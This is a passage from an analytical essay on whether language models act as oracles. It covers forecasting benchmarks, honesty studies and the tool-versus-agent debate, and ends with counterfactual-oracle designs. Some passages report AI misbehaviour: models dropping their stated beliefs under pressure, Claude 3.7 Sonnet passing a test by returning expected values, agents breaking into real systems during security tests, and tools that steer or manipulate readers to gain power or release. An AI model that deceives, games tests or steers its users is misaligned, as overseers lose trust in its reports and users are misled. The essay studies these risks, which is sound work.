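The oracle of the 2012 debate knew far more than its users, and many people have doubted that language models do. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes oracles from "language agents", its term for learned systems that can only output text. The term is broader than "agent" as used here, because it covers plain text predictors such as GPT-3. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had assumed that an oracle would be at least as intelligent as a person and would run on an isolated computer that its owners could reset. A language agent may do more than answer questions and, more importantly, may be less intelligent than a person.

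Kenton and colleagues didn't mean this to be reassuring. They disagreed with the many researchers who thought that a system limited to text could do little serious harm. Dropping the assumption of great intelligence let them discuss the deceptive or manipulative language that existing systems might produce because of mistakes in how developers set up their training.

Later writers made the stronger claim that language models are not even remotely like oracles. They argued that an oracle looks up facts and reasons from them in transparent logical steps, while a language model imitates people, who do this badly. This may fairly describe what happens inside a model, but the usual idea of an oracle is broader and depends only on what the system can do to the world. A machine that imitated experts and gave better answers than any of them would be as useful and as dangerous as one that looked everything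 up.

A better test uses the three measures of how oracle-like a system is: whether it only answers questions, how much it knows, and whether it reports what it believes. Many current products clearly fail the first because they also act as agents. The other two are harder to judge.

### Forecasting before 2026

Forecasting is a good test of knowledge because the answers can't be in the training text, and for years language models did badly at it. GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a Brier score of 0.131 on ForecastBench, a standard test. Lower scores are better; superforecasters score 0.081, and someone who always answers 50% would score 0.25. In late 2024, the median forecast from members of the public ranked above every language model on the test. In mid-2025, the forecasting website Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with 96 AI systems, and every professional did better than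 every system.

Post-training also seemed to make models less like oracles. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) compared the model's confidence with its rate of correct answers on multiple-choice exam questions. The two differed by less than one percentage point on average for the base model, and by about seven points after post-training. This is probably because the pretraining loss rewards accurate probabilities, while training for human approval often doesn't.

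People therefore had good evidence in 2023 that language models were far from being oracles, but most of the evidence about the models' knowledge is now out of date.

### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which gives AI systems 500 new yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Software uses public data to generate half of them, such as whether the Philippines will have more riots than usual in a particular 30-day period. The rest come from forecasting sites and from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. One was whether the United States would report at least 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu before 2026.

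The superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024, so they and the newest systems have no questions in common. To compare them, the Institute adjusts each score for the question's difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's. If the market gave an event a probability of 0.7, a forecaster gave it 0.8, and the event happened, the adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. A negative score means the forecaster beat the market. For questions generated from data, a statistical model estimates the difficulty from how other forecasters did.

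In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). Extending the trend in a straight line, they expected models to match superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

Parity with superforecasters came slightly earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was slightly behind overall, but a gap that large would arise by chance 41% of the time between equally accurate forecasters. On market questions alone, it ranked above the superforecasters.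 The evidence of parity was weaker for the other systems. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the corresponding chance was about 15%, which is too high to establish a difference but does not show that they are as accurate as superforecasters.

Metaculus runs a competition called FutureEval that compares bots (programs built around language models) with professional forecasters on the same questions. According to Metaculus, 173 bots answered 297 questions in spring 2026, and ten professionals answered 99 of them. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, while the bots had an hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus formed a team from the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals hadn't answered, so a bot couldn't get onto the team through luck on the shared questions. On yes-or-no questions,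 each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

The bot team's score on such a question is

100 × ln(b / p)

where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what actually happened. If the professionals gave an event 80%, the bots gave it 65.5%, and it happened, the bots score 100 × ln(0.655/0.8), or about −20. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well.

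| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The scores fell in early 2025 partly because Metaculus added numerical and multiple-choice questions, which were hard for the bots of the time. The summer 2026 gap is tiny, equivalent to the bots giving 79.8% to something that happened when the professionals gave it 80%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935, meaning two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 94% of the time.

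Four of the ten professionals still did better than every bot that summer, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Most bots were much worse than the best ones, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

People and bots also compete in the seasonal Metaculus Cup. In July 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot a 15% chance of winning that summer's Cup. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won the Cup for the first time. One win doesn't mean much, because the Cup has only about fifty questions and luck plays a large part, but it fits the FutureEval results.

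Some experienced forecasters have changed their minds as well. Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says that they now come close, mainly because they are so thorough. For one question, an AI forecaster read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's files. De Neufville works with Preseen, the company that built it, and so has an interest in the matter, but also says that the systems are sometimes overconfident, misapply probability or miss connections that other forecasters would make.

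### Is the human baseline fair?

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*. It objects that ForecastBench compares improving AI systems with people who made one set of forecasts in July 2024, mostly working alone. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and update their forecasts as news comes in, and research has found that they do better in teams than individually. The Institute itself says that its comparison becomes less reliable with time and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

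This is a good objection to ForecastBench, but it doesn't apply to FutureEval, where a team of professionals answered the same questions in the same week and could talk to one another. Good Judgment itself cited Metaculus as a benchmark with fresh human forecasts. Until then, Metaculus's professionals had beaten the bots by a large margin, but that margin nearly disappeared in the two seasons of 2026. Metaculus questions resolve within months, though, so neither test measures how well AI systems predict events ten years ahead.

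Good Judgment also objects to some of ForecastBench's market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, because answering them is a matter of looking up data, which is easy for a machine. It would prefer questions that governments and companies need answered. This matters for comparing language models with oracles because people would presumably consult an oracle about problems that don't have a table of past results.

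### Do the systems just copy the market?

ForecastBench gives most competitors the market price from ten days before the deadline. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 mostly repeated this price. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and it gave exactly the same number on 26 of 122 questions. GPT-4.5's score on these questions therefore reflected the bettors' accuracy more than the model's own forecasting ability.

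In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared every entry with the market to see how common the problem was. Of 527 entries with enough answered questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None was demonstrably better after a correction for the number of entries, which is needed because a few of 527 will look good by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, with average squared errors 0.022 and 0.017 lower than the market's.

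Each of these two results would be statistically significant on its own. Dominus argues that it is fair to consider them on their own because other people had singled out the superforecasters and Cassi beforehand. This argument works for the superforecasters but less well for Cassi, which the Institute had singled out because it was already scoring well on many of the same questions.

The superforecasters also saw the market prices, and some referred to them in their explanations. The claim of parity therefore still holds, but it means only that the best AI system and the superforecasters both improved slightly on the market price when they could see it.

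Models do much worse on market questions when they aren't given the market price. The Institute runs its own simple models on the same questions with and without the price. On its accuracy index, where always guessing 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, these models typically scored 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9. But these models also had no search engine, so their results are a poor guide to how well the best systems can do without a market price.

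The Financial Times tested an AI system on interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve. According to Good Judgment, the system only matched the market, and its explanation for one forecast cited heavy reliance on market-based trackers. Good Judgment's superforecasters were more confident than the market that rates would fall in September 2025, and they were right. One correct forecast is weak evidence of better judgement, but the test illustrates a limitation of systems that follow the market. They can't help users spot the market's errors, and they are of little use where there is no market.

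### How good is a score of 69?

In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) reports overall index scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models without special preparation. Harford notes that all these scores are closer to guessing than to perfection. A forecaster who gave a 68.9% chance to each of a list of events that all happened would also score 68.9.

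The index is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the difficulty-adjusted Brier score. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25 and therefore an index of 50. Dominus found that scores from different dates aren't comparable, because the adjustment depends on the current pool of questions. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell by 4.7 points in four months although their forecasts hadn't changed.

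A score of 100 requires knowing exactly what will happen, which may be impossible, so a score well below 100 doesn't necessarily mean that superforecasters and AI systems know very little. If every question concerned an event with a true chance of 90%, a forecaster who knew this and always answered 0.9 would have an expected Brier score of 0.09 and an index of only 70. Nobody could expect to do better without evidence about which of the events would happen.

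### Does chance limit forecasting to the human level?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, that trained people in many areas have already removed nearly all the error that isn't due to chance. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. AI has beaten debaters and canvassers at easier kinds of persuasion, such as changing someone's view of a policy or getting them to give part of a bonus to charity, but those results don't settle the prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

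The formula for the expected Brier score makes their argument about forecasting clearer:

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part comes from chance, and the second from the difference between the forecast q and the true probability p. Better forecasting reduces only the second part. If chance accounted for 0.075 of the superforecasters' 0.081, even a perfect forecaster would barely beat them. If it accounted for 0.04, a better forecaster could halve their error. Nobody can observe p for a single election, so we can't tell from the scores alone which case is closer to the truth.

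The uncertainty of an event also depends on what the forecaster knows. An election may look like a coin toss to someone who has read the national polls and fairly certain to someone who has also studied every district. A system that can read much more than any person might therefore face less uncertainty. This is the weakest point in Kapoor and Narayanan's argument, since a machine may not share the limits of a human team with a week to work.

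Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses some evidence for a ceiling on forecasting accuracy. A 2010 study by Daniel Reeves and coauthors compared prediction markets with simple statistical models, and found that the markets' typical error was only 3% smaller for American football games and 6% smaller for films' box office takings. If the information that people bring to a market improves predictions so little, there may be little useful information left to find.

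However, sports leagues try to make games hard to predict. They cap salaries and give weak teams the first choice of new players, because people don't want to watch a match with a certain winner. In the football study, the markets' Brier score was about 0.04 better than a constant guess of 50%. The professionals on Metaculus, who answer many questions about geopolitics, beat that guess by about 0.13. Events outside sport are evidently more predictable, so a ceiling on accuracy found in football may not apply to them.

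Astral Codex Ten puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best people at about 70%, and estimates how far by analogy with earlier advances, such as the gap that opened between people and machines in chess. If skilled people have bid a prediction market to 50% on an event that will happen, these estimates imply that the best possible AI would on average give the event a probability between 54% and 62%. The calculation is very rough by the essay's own account, but it gives a reason to doubt that a superhuman forecaster would be nearly certain about everything.

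Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction would be wrong if AI systems clearly and repeatedly beat teams of skilled people on the same geopolitical questions, with the people free to use ordinary tools. FutureEval could show a large lead within a season. Its margin of error was about 3.6 points either way with 99 shared questions in spring 2026, so a lead as large as the 20 points professionals had in 2025 would be obvious. Establishing a lead of 1.25 points would take roughly 830 questions, and a lead that small would not refute a prediction about AI "meaningfully" beating people.

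The results so far fit both views, because a system that has just reached the human level looks the same whether it is about to stop there or pass it. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten expected to have a good idea of which view is right within a year and a decisive answer within two.

A limit on how accurately events can be forecast would make an oracle less powerful only on questions where chance affects the answer. Chance does not affect whether a mathematical statement is true. AI systems have recently solved famous mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, so their knowledge has already passed the human limit in at least one field.

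### Questions about what would happen if

Most benchmark questions are about what will happen. People who want advice usually need to know what would happen if they did something, as the finance ministry did when it asked which of ten plans would cost least. A model that predicts events accurately won't necessarily predict the effects of an action accurately.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as "If the opposition wins the election, how likely is a stock market crash?" The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, and sometimes seemed not to understand what a condition was. In November 2026 the researchers still thought the systems were worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters, though they expected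 gradual improvement. They were preparing a benchmark to measure the difference.

Even a correct answer to a conditional question can mislead. Suppose that the economy is bad in half of all election years. The opposition wins 80% of the time when it is bad and 20% of the time when it is good. A bad economy stays bad the next year with a probability of 70%, and a good one turns bad with a probability of 10%, whoever wins. The chance of a bad economy after an opposition victory is then

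0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58

and after a defeat it is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22. An oracle that reported these numbers would be right, but a voter who took them as a reason to vote against the opposition would be making a mistake, because in this example the result of the election has no effect on the economy.

The remedy is to ask about each starting point separately. After a bad year for the economy, the chance of another is 70% whoever wins, so the apparent effect disappears. Ten yes-or-no factors give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a panel of people, but a machine could cover them all if someone paid the computing cost. At least one company does something similar, though Alexander knows of no study of how well it works. The method fails if an important factor is missing from the list.

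Causal forecasts are hard to grade because nobody can rerun an election with a different winner. The Institute's researchers are using the strategy game Freeciv, where they can load a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to see the true effect of the change. Freeciv is much simpler than the real world, but it may at least show whether AI systems can tell causes from correlations.

### Forecasts of AI itself

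Language models are also weak at forecasting AI progress, as are human forecasters. Alexander notes that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems that year. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. One of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI that November.

Events given a 5% chance sometimes happen, so a single miss proves little, but this one is part of a pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

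Forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a February 2026 survey in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2033. The best systems had matched the baseline by July. Many of the superforecasters had also said that an AI win on this benchmark wouldn't mean much, partly because so many systems were competing that one might win by luck.

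These errors probably occur because good forecasters give extra weight to things staying as they are. Metaculus tells its own bots to do this because the world usually changes slowly. This works well for most elections and wars but badly for a technology that keeps speeding up. Forecasting systems are therefore least reliable on a subject that people worried about AI would most like to ask them about.

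### Do models say what they believe?

A language model can know the right answer and still give a different one, so more knowledge doesn't automatically make it more honest. To test honesty, researchers need evidence of what a model believes besides the answer it gives.

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a classifier on a model's internal activity while it processed true and false statements. The classifier then labeled new statements as true or false with 71% to 83% accuracy, depending on the model. This suggests that models represent something like truth internally, though the classifier may have partly detected something correlated with truth, such as how common a statement is.

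The MASK benchmark, which Ren, Agarwal and colleagues published in 2025, first asks a model neutral questions to establish what it believes, then puts it under pressure to say otherwise, for example by giving it the job of defending a company's reputation. Many leading models contradicted their earlier answers. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest about them.

Both studies used models that are now old, but some of the 2026 experiments already described had similar results. Yao and colleagues found that released models sometimes abandoned correct answers, even those they were most confident in, when a user merely expressed doubt. Claude Sonnet 4.5's forecast of a coin flip favoured the task it preferred. Astral Codex Ten observes that an assistant asked a contested political question will usually say it has no opinion, and at worst will infer the user's opinion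 and repeat it.

The forecasting results are more encouraging because they limit how far a successful system's forecasts can differ from its beliefs. If a forecaster's beliefs are correct, shifting every probability it reports 20 percentage points away from them worsens its expected Brier score by 0.2² = 0.04, twice the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters. A system that did this routinely could match superforecasters only if its private beliefs were far more accurate than theirs.

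Smaller distortions are much harder to detect. A shift of seven percentage points, about the size of GPT-4's calibration error after post-training, adds only 0.005. A shift of 20 points on one question in a hundred adds 0.0004 on average. The ministry's oracle, which favoured data centres whenever two plans were nearly equal, could therefore have an excellent forecasting record.

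## Do question-answering systems stay question-answering systems?

Language models first reached the public as systems that answer questions, but many now also edit files, send messages and run programs. Years before these models existed, writers on AI safety were arguing about whether this would happen. If it usually does, a safe oracle protects people only until someone lets it take actions as well as answer questions.

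### The map service and its critics

In 2012, Karnofsky proposed that advanced AI should work like Google Maps, partly because he thought it probably would anyway. He argued that almost all software could already run as a tool. IBM's Watson acted as an agent when it played a television quiz show, but it could just as easily have displayed its best answers with a score for each. Karnofsky also thought that intelligence probably works by scoring possible actions before carrying any out, so programmers could keep the scoring and leave out the action. Even a system that improved itself could stop after a set number of rounds and produce a better tool.

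Yudkowsky replied a few weeks later, in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (Yudkowsky, 2012), that this hides most of the difficulty. To plan for any goal, a tool would have to work out what the user wants, predict the effects of actions, search for a good plan and explain it. The search alone can be very hard. People needed about 30 years to find a method that solves every position of a Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves, though anyone can check a solution by making the moves. A system that beat people at problems like this would have to do original research and write its own programs.

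Explaining the plan is hard too. The full reason for a chess computer's recommended move is a tree of billions of possible continuations. A developer could have the system pick whichever explanation gives the user the most accurate beliefs, but the system would then be choosing words for their effect on a reader. Yudkowsky borrows an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers that death is certain and near. This prediction comes true only because the patient reads it, despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

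This doesn't show that every tool is dangerous. Karnofsky had in mind a program that prints the top of a scored list, with wording that isn't selected for its effect on the reader. Language models are different because training on human ratings rewards explanations that readers like. Yudkowsky's worry therefore applies to them, even though no programmer wrote a rule to select words for their effect.

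Yudkowsky also denied that software normally makes suggestions. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs place orders without asking anyone. People notice only the programs that consult them, though far more programs don't.

### Would a tool recommend giving itself power?

Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* gives a reason why even a tool with no goals might become an agent. Suppose the tool's owner asks it for the best plan to achieve some goal. The best plan makes the most effective use of the owner's resources, which include the tool. If the tool is more capable than anything else the owner has, the best plan for almost any goal is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal.

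For example, a tax office with two million unprocessed returns might ask an AI how to clear the backlog soonest. Each clerk can check 50 of the AI's recommendations a day, while the AI could decide every case overnight, so the fastest plan is to let it do so. The system needs no ambition to recommend this, and it would recommend a rival product if that were faster.

The argument works only if the system considers plans that involve itself. Google Maps searches through roads, so it can't recommend giving itself a larger role, but a language model can discuss any plan that people can describe. A plan that gives the system a larger role also has to be the best answer, which depends on the question. If the office asks only for speed, human checking counts as a delay, but if it asks for the fastest plan in which a clerk decides every case, the AI remains a tool. Telling the system to suggest a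 plan and then stop makes no difference, because that doesn't change which plan is best.

The owner can also reject the plan. Armstrong replies that the owner may not notice what it does. A complicated plan might turn the tool into an agent as a side effect, or the plan might simply arrange for people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice. Armstrong adds that a tool might hide this part of the plan, depending on its preferences. But a tool with no preference about whether anyone adopts its plan has no reason to hide anything, so this last step assumes the kind of goals that the argument was meant to do without.

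### Gwern's two arguments

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that people will choose agents over tools because agents are worth more to their users, and because learning to choose actions also makes a system better at reasoning.

The first argument is that people want results, and answers are only a means to them. A driver, for example, wants directions in order to reach a destination. People also slow the process down, and as the AI improves, its owner gains more by removing them. Suppose an AI takes 90 minutes to prepare a piece of work and a person takes 10 minutes to check it. Removing the person cuts the total from 100 minutes to 90, which is hardly worth the risk. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster, its part takes 0.9 minutes and the total is 10.9. Removing the person then makes the whole process about twelve times as fast.

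Having a person check a program's suggestions can even make the results worse. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. At first the person chose most of the moves, but later mainly picked among the program's suggestions. Gwern writes that by around 2007, teams increasingly won because the other team's human player made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

But chess is an easy case for this argument because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. In most other work, the person also knows things about the goal that nobody told the machine. Whether checking is worthwhile depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose a check costs £10 and catches half of all mistakes, and a mistake costs £5,000. If the AI makes a mistake in one case out of 100, checking prevents £25 of losses per case on average, which is more than the check costs. If it makes a mistake in one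 case out of 1,000, checking prevents only £2.50 of losses, and a sensible buyer stops. But buyers count the costs that fall on them, so if most of the £5,000 falls on strangers, the buyer will stop checking much too early.

Gwern's second argument is that a system learns faster if it can choose what to look at. Suppose a system has to find the temperature, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a glue fails. If it gets test results at random temperatures, it needs a thousand or more to find the answer to within about a degree. If it can choose the tests, it can try 500 first, then 250 or 750, and halve the range each time. Ten tests are enough, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Trial and error can also make a system better than the people it learned from. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned to predict human players' moves, and then became better than any of them by playing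 against itself.

Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It is about performance and doesn't show that the agent is safe, since an agent that could limit itself to answering might still take other actions.

The bigger problem is that "action" here covers things as different as concentrating on one part of a picture, choosing which test to run, and buying shares. The evidence shows that reasoning improves when a system can choose what to examine and what to try, but a system can do most of that without being able to spend money or send email. AlphaGo's practice moves, for example, affected nothing outside a simulated board. The exception is knowledge that comes only from intervening in the world, such as how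 customers would react to a price that no shop has ever charged. Trial and error may also give a system goals that nobody intended, even if its finished version only answers questions.

By 2016 Karnofsky had moved towards the critics. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky wrote that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool, and that modern methods made it extremely hard to see how a system reached its conclusions. Karnofsky still saw some potential in tools, but thought the approach was now more likely to prove infeasible.

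### From chat models to agents

For a while, events seemed to support Karnofsky's original view. The most capable general systems of the early 2020s were text predictors, and the typical product in early 2023 was a chat assistant that answered from what it had learned in training. But that year OpenAI began to let ChatGPT search the web and run code. Google followed in December 2024 with a prototype that could operate websites. In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year.

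*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book Yudkowsky co-wrote, attributes this to demand, since users want agents and investors are excited about them. Yudkowsky is not neutral in this debate, but the explanation fits what the companies said and did.

Developers also began to train models by rewarding them for completing tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the result. This supports Gwern's second argument, at least in those fields. This training also produced some unwanted behaviour. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, sometimes passed a programming test by returning the expected values instead of writing a working program.

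METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second figure is very uncertain (5.3 to 66 hours) because METR had few tasks that long. In November METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length was doubling every 3.6 months.

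These time horizons don't measure how long an agent can work alone, as METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Multiplying the length of a task by the same factor also doesn't always add the same difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so the measure exaggerates early progress more than recent progress.

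Agents are still weak where success is hard to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Gwern's case is therefore weakest for work that depends on judgement, because developers have no reliable reward to train on and buyers have good reason to keep a person in charge.

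The companies that sell agents employ safety researchers and test their models before release. Karnofsky had expected instead that anyone who released a powerful agent to get ahead of rivals would be ignoring conventional caution, and so would have no use for theories of AI safety. Accidents have happened despite the companies' precautions, and in 2026 several leading developers disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' real computer systems during security tests.

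### When somebody carries out every answer

A system can become an agent without any change to the model. All it takes is a short program around a model that only answers questions:

1. Ask the model which next step would do most to achieve the goal, given the record so far.
2. Carry out that step.
3. Add the result to the record and start again.

Suppose a landlord uses such a program to fill an empty building by June. The model's first answer is to advertise, and the program places the advertisements. When few people reply, the next answer is to cut the rent. When the city refuses a permit for a large sign, the next answer is a way around the refusal. The model might start afresh with each question and have no preference about who lives in the building. But the question contains the goal, the record serves as memory, and the program carries out the answers. The combined system is an agent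 because it selects steps for their consequences.

An honest model doesn't make the combination safe. "What would do most to fill the building with tenants?" is a factual question, and the true answer may be to lie about the damp. A consequence-blind predictor would give that answer as it would any other.

A person who does whatever the model recommends can take the place of the program. This is the less obvious route in Armstrong's argument, where people constantly consult a tool and always follow its advice, and it doesn't require a clever plot. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that making decisions accounts for 21.6% of work requests to ChatGPT in the United States. Most of these users presumably think about the answer before they act, and as long as they sometimes refuse to follow it, they are doing more than carrying out the model's recommendations.

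Refusing gets harder as the chain gets longer. Suppose a careful person would reject one recommendation in 100. Someone who follows a single recommendation without thinking has a 1% chance of doing something they would regret. Over 200 steps, the chance is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, if the bad recommendations occur independently. Reading each step for one minute would take more than three hours, so the person will probably start to skim.

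This kind of agent still has some advantages over a model with its own goals. The goal is written in plain words, anyone can read the record, and the agent stops when nobody asks the next question. The model also has no reason to resist being switched off, although when asked how to reach the goal, it could correctly answer with a step that keeps the program running.

### Most people still ask questions

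The case against Gwern's prediction is that agents have joined question-answering systems without replacing them. OpenAI's September 2025 study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, classified 49% of consumer messages as "asking", or seeking information or advice. According to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, another 40% were "doing", or requests for the model to perform a task, and 11% expressed feelings or views. Many of the "doing" messages ask for a piece of writing, which the user can read and throw away. So well over half of messages lead only to text.

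More recent figures are similar. Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026) reports that practical advice is now the largest category, at 28.1% of requests, while coding help makes up only 4.6%. According to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*, asking is still the most common use outside work, though people at work are more than twice as likely to want a task done.

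However, these figures leave out the places where agents are most common. OpenAI notes that its data exclude business accounts and Codex, its coding agent. Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* that work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of consumer requests, but some of that work may have moved to the excluded products. Counting messages also understates the importance of agents, because a question about a recipe and an instruction that starts a day of programming each count as one message.

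The better reply to Gwern is that people can still choose to keep answers and actions apart. The same model can answer questions in one product and control a computer in another, depending on the software around it. A developer can have that software show each action to a person and wait for approval. This is close to what Karnofsky proposed, even though nobody can separate the calculating from the acting inside the network. Buyers have reasons to want this where mistakes are expensive and hard to reverse. A drug company can have a model suggest molecules and still leave the trials to doctors. A separate predictor could also check the actions agents propose, which is one of the uses Bengio has in mind for Scientist AI.

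But a choice like this is hard to maintain when rivals choose differently. Gwern's example is the American military, which insisted that a person would always make the final decision in drone warfare. By 2019, its papers had begun to discuss autonomous weapons whose decisions people could only audit afterwards. Laws and liability can help by making the buyer pay for harm to strangers.

A developer that sells only answers also can't control whether its customers act on them automatically. It might sell an investment fund the probability that a share price will rise, and give its model no access to the market. The fund then needs only a few lines of code to buy the share whenever the probability goes above 60%.

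## Can a predictor be built that gains nothing by steering its readers?

A forecaster that scores better when its readers panic has an incentive to make them panic, even if it can only answer questions. Researchers have proposed several designs that would remove this incentive. Most change how the system is scored or how much it can choose. Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI is more ambitious and would change both the training data and the training process.

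### Grading only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, start from a deliberately pessimistic assumption. The oracle is far more intelligent than its users and picks its answers to maximise a reward. At least one possible answer would trick somebody into releasing it, which would earn it the highest reward there is. Switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer would remove the reason to give that answer, but it would also remove any reason to give a useful one. Their "counterfactual oracle" works like this:

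1. Someone asks a question whose answer a machine can check later, such as what profit a company will make next quarter.
2. The oracle answers.
3. With a small probability, chosen at random, the software hides the answer from everyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.
4. If the answer is hidden, an automatic system waits for the outcome, grades the answer with a proper scoring rule and gives the oracle its reward.
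5. If the answer isn't hidden, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

The reward is therefore

R = I × S(F, o)

where S is the scoring rule, F is the true value, o is the oracle's answer, and I is 1 if the answer is hidden and 0 if it isn't. A manipulative answer works only if somebody reads it, and in that case the oracle earns nothing. The best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody sees the forecast.

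In the newspaper and bank example, the chance of a run is 0.10 if the forecast stays hidden. A forecast of 0.10 then has an expected Brier score of 0.09, while a forecast of 0.98 scores 0.09 + 0.88² = 0.86, which is far worse, so the oracle gives 0.10 and the bank survives.

The design depends on how often the software hides an answer. If the newspaper asks 1,000 questions a year and the software hides 1% of the answers, the newspaper gets ten graded answers a year and needs 100 years to collect 1,000. Hiding 10% reduces this to ten years, but the newspaper then misses 100 answers a year, some of which might have been warnings.

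A developer who is short of data will be tempted to grade the published forecasts too. This provides 1,000 grades a year, but it again gives the predictor a reason to steer. If the newspaper hides 1% of its forecasts and grades all of them equally, the best-scoring forecast for the bank is about 0.97, with an expected score of 0.03, and the bank fails. The harmless forecast of 0.10 scores best only if the newspaper hides more than one forecast in eleven.

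### Forecasts for a world without the forecast

A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. The network learned to predict almost perfectly what profits would be without publication, but its published predictions stayed wrong. For example, it predicted 6 for a company that would have made 6. Publishing that prediction changed the profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, whereas a published prediction of 10.5 would have come true.

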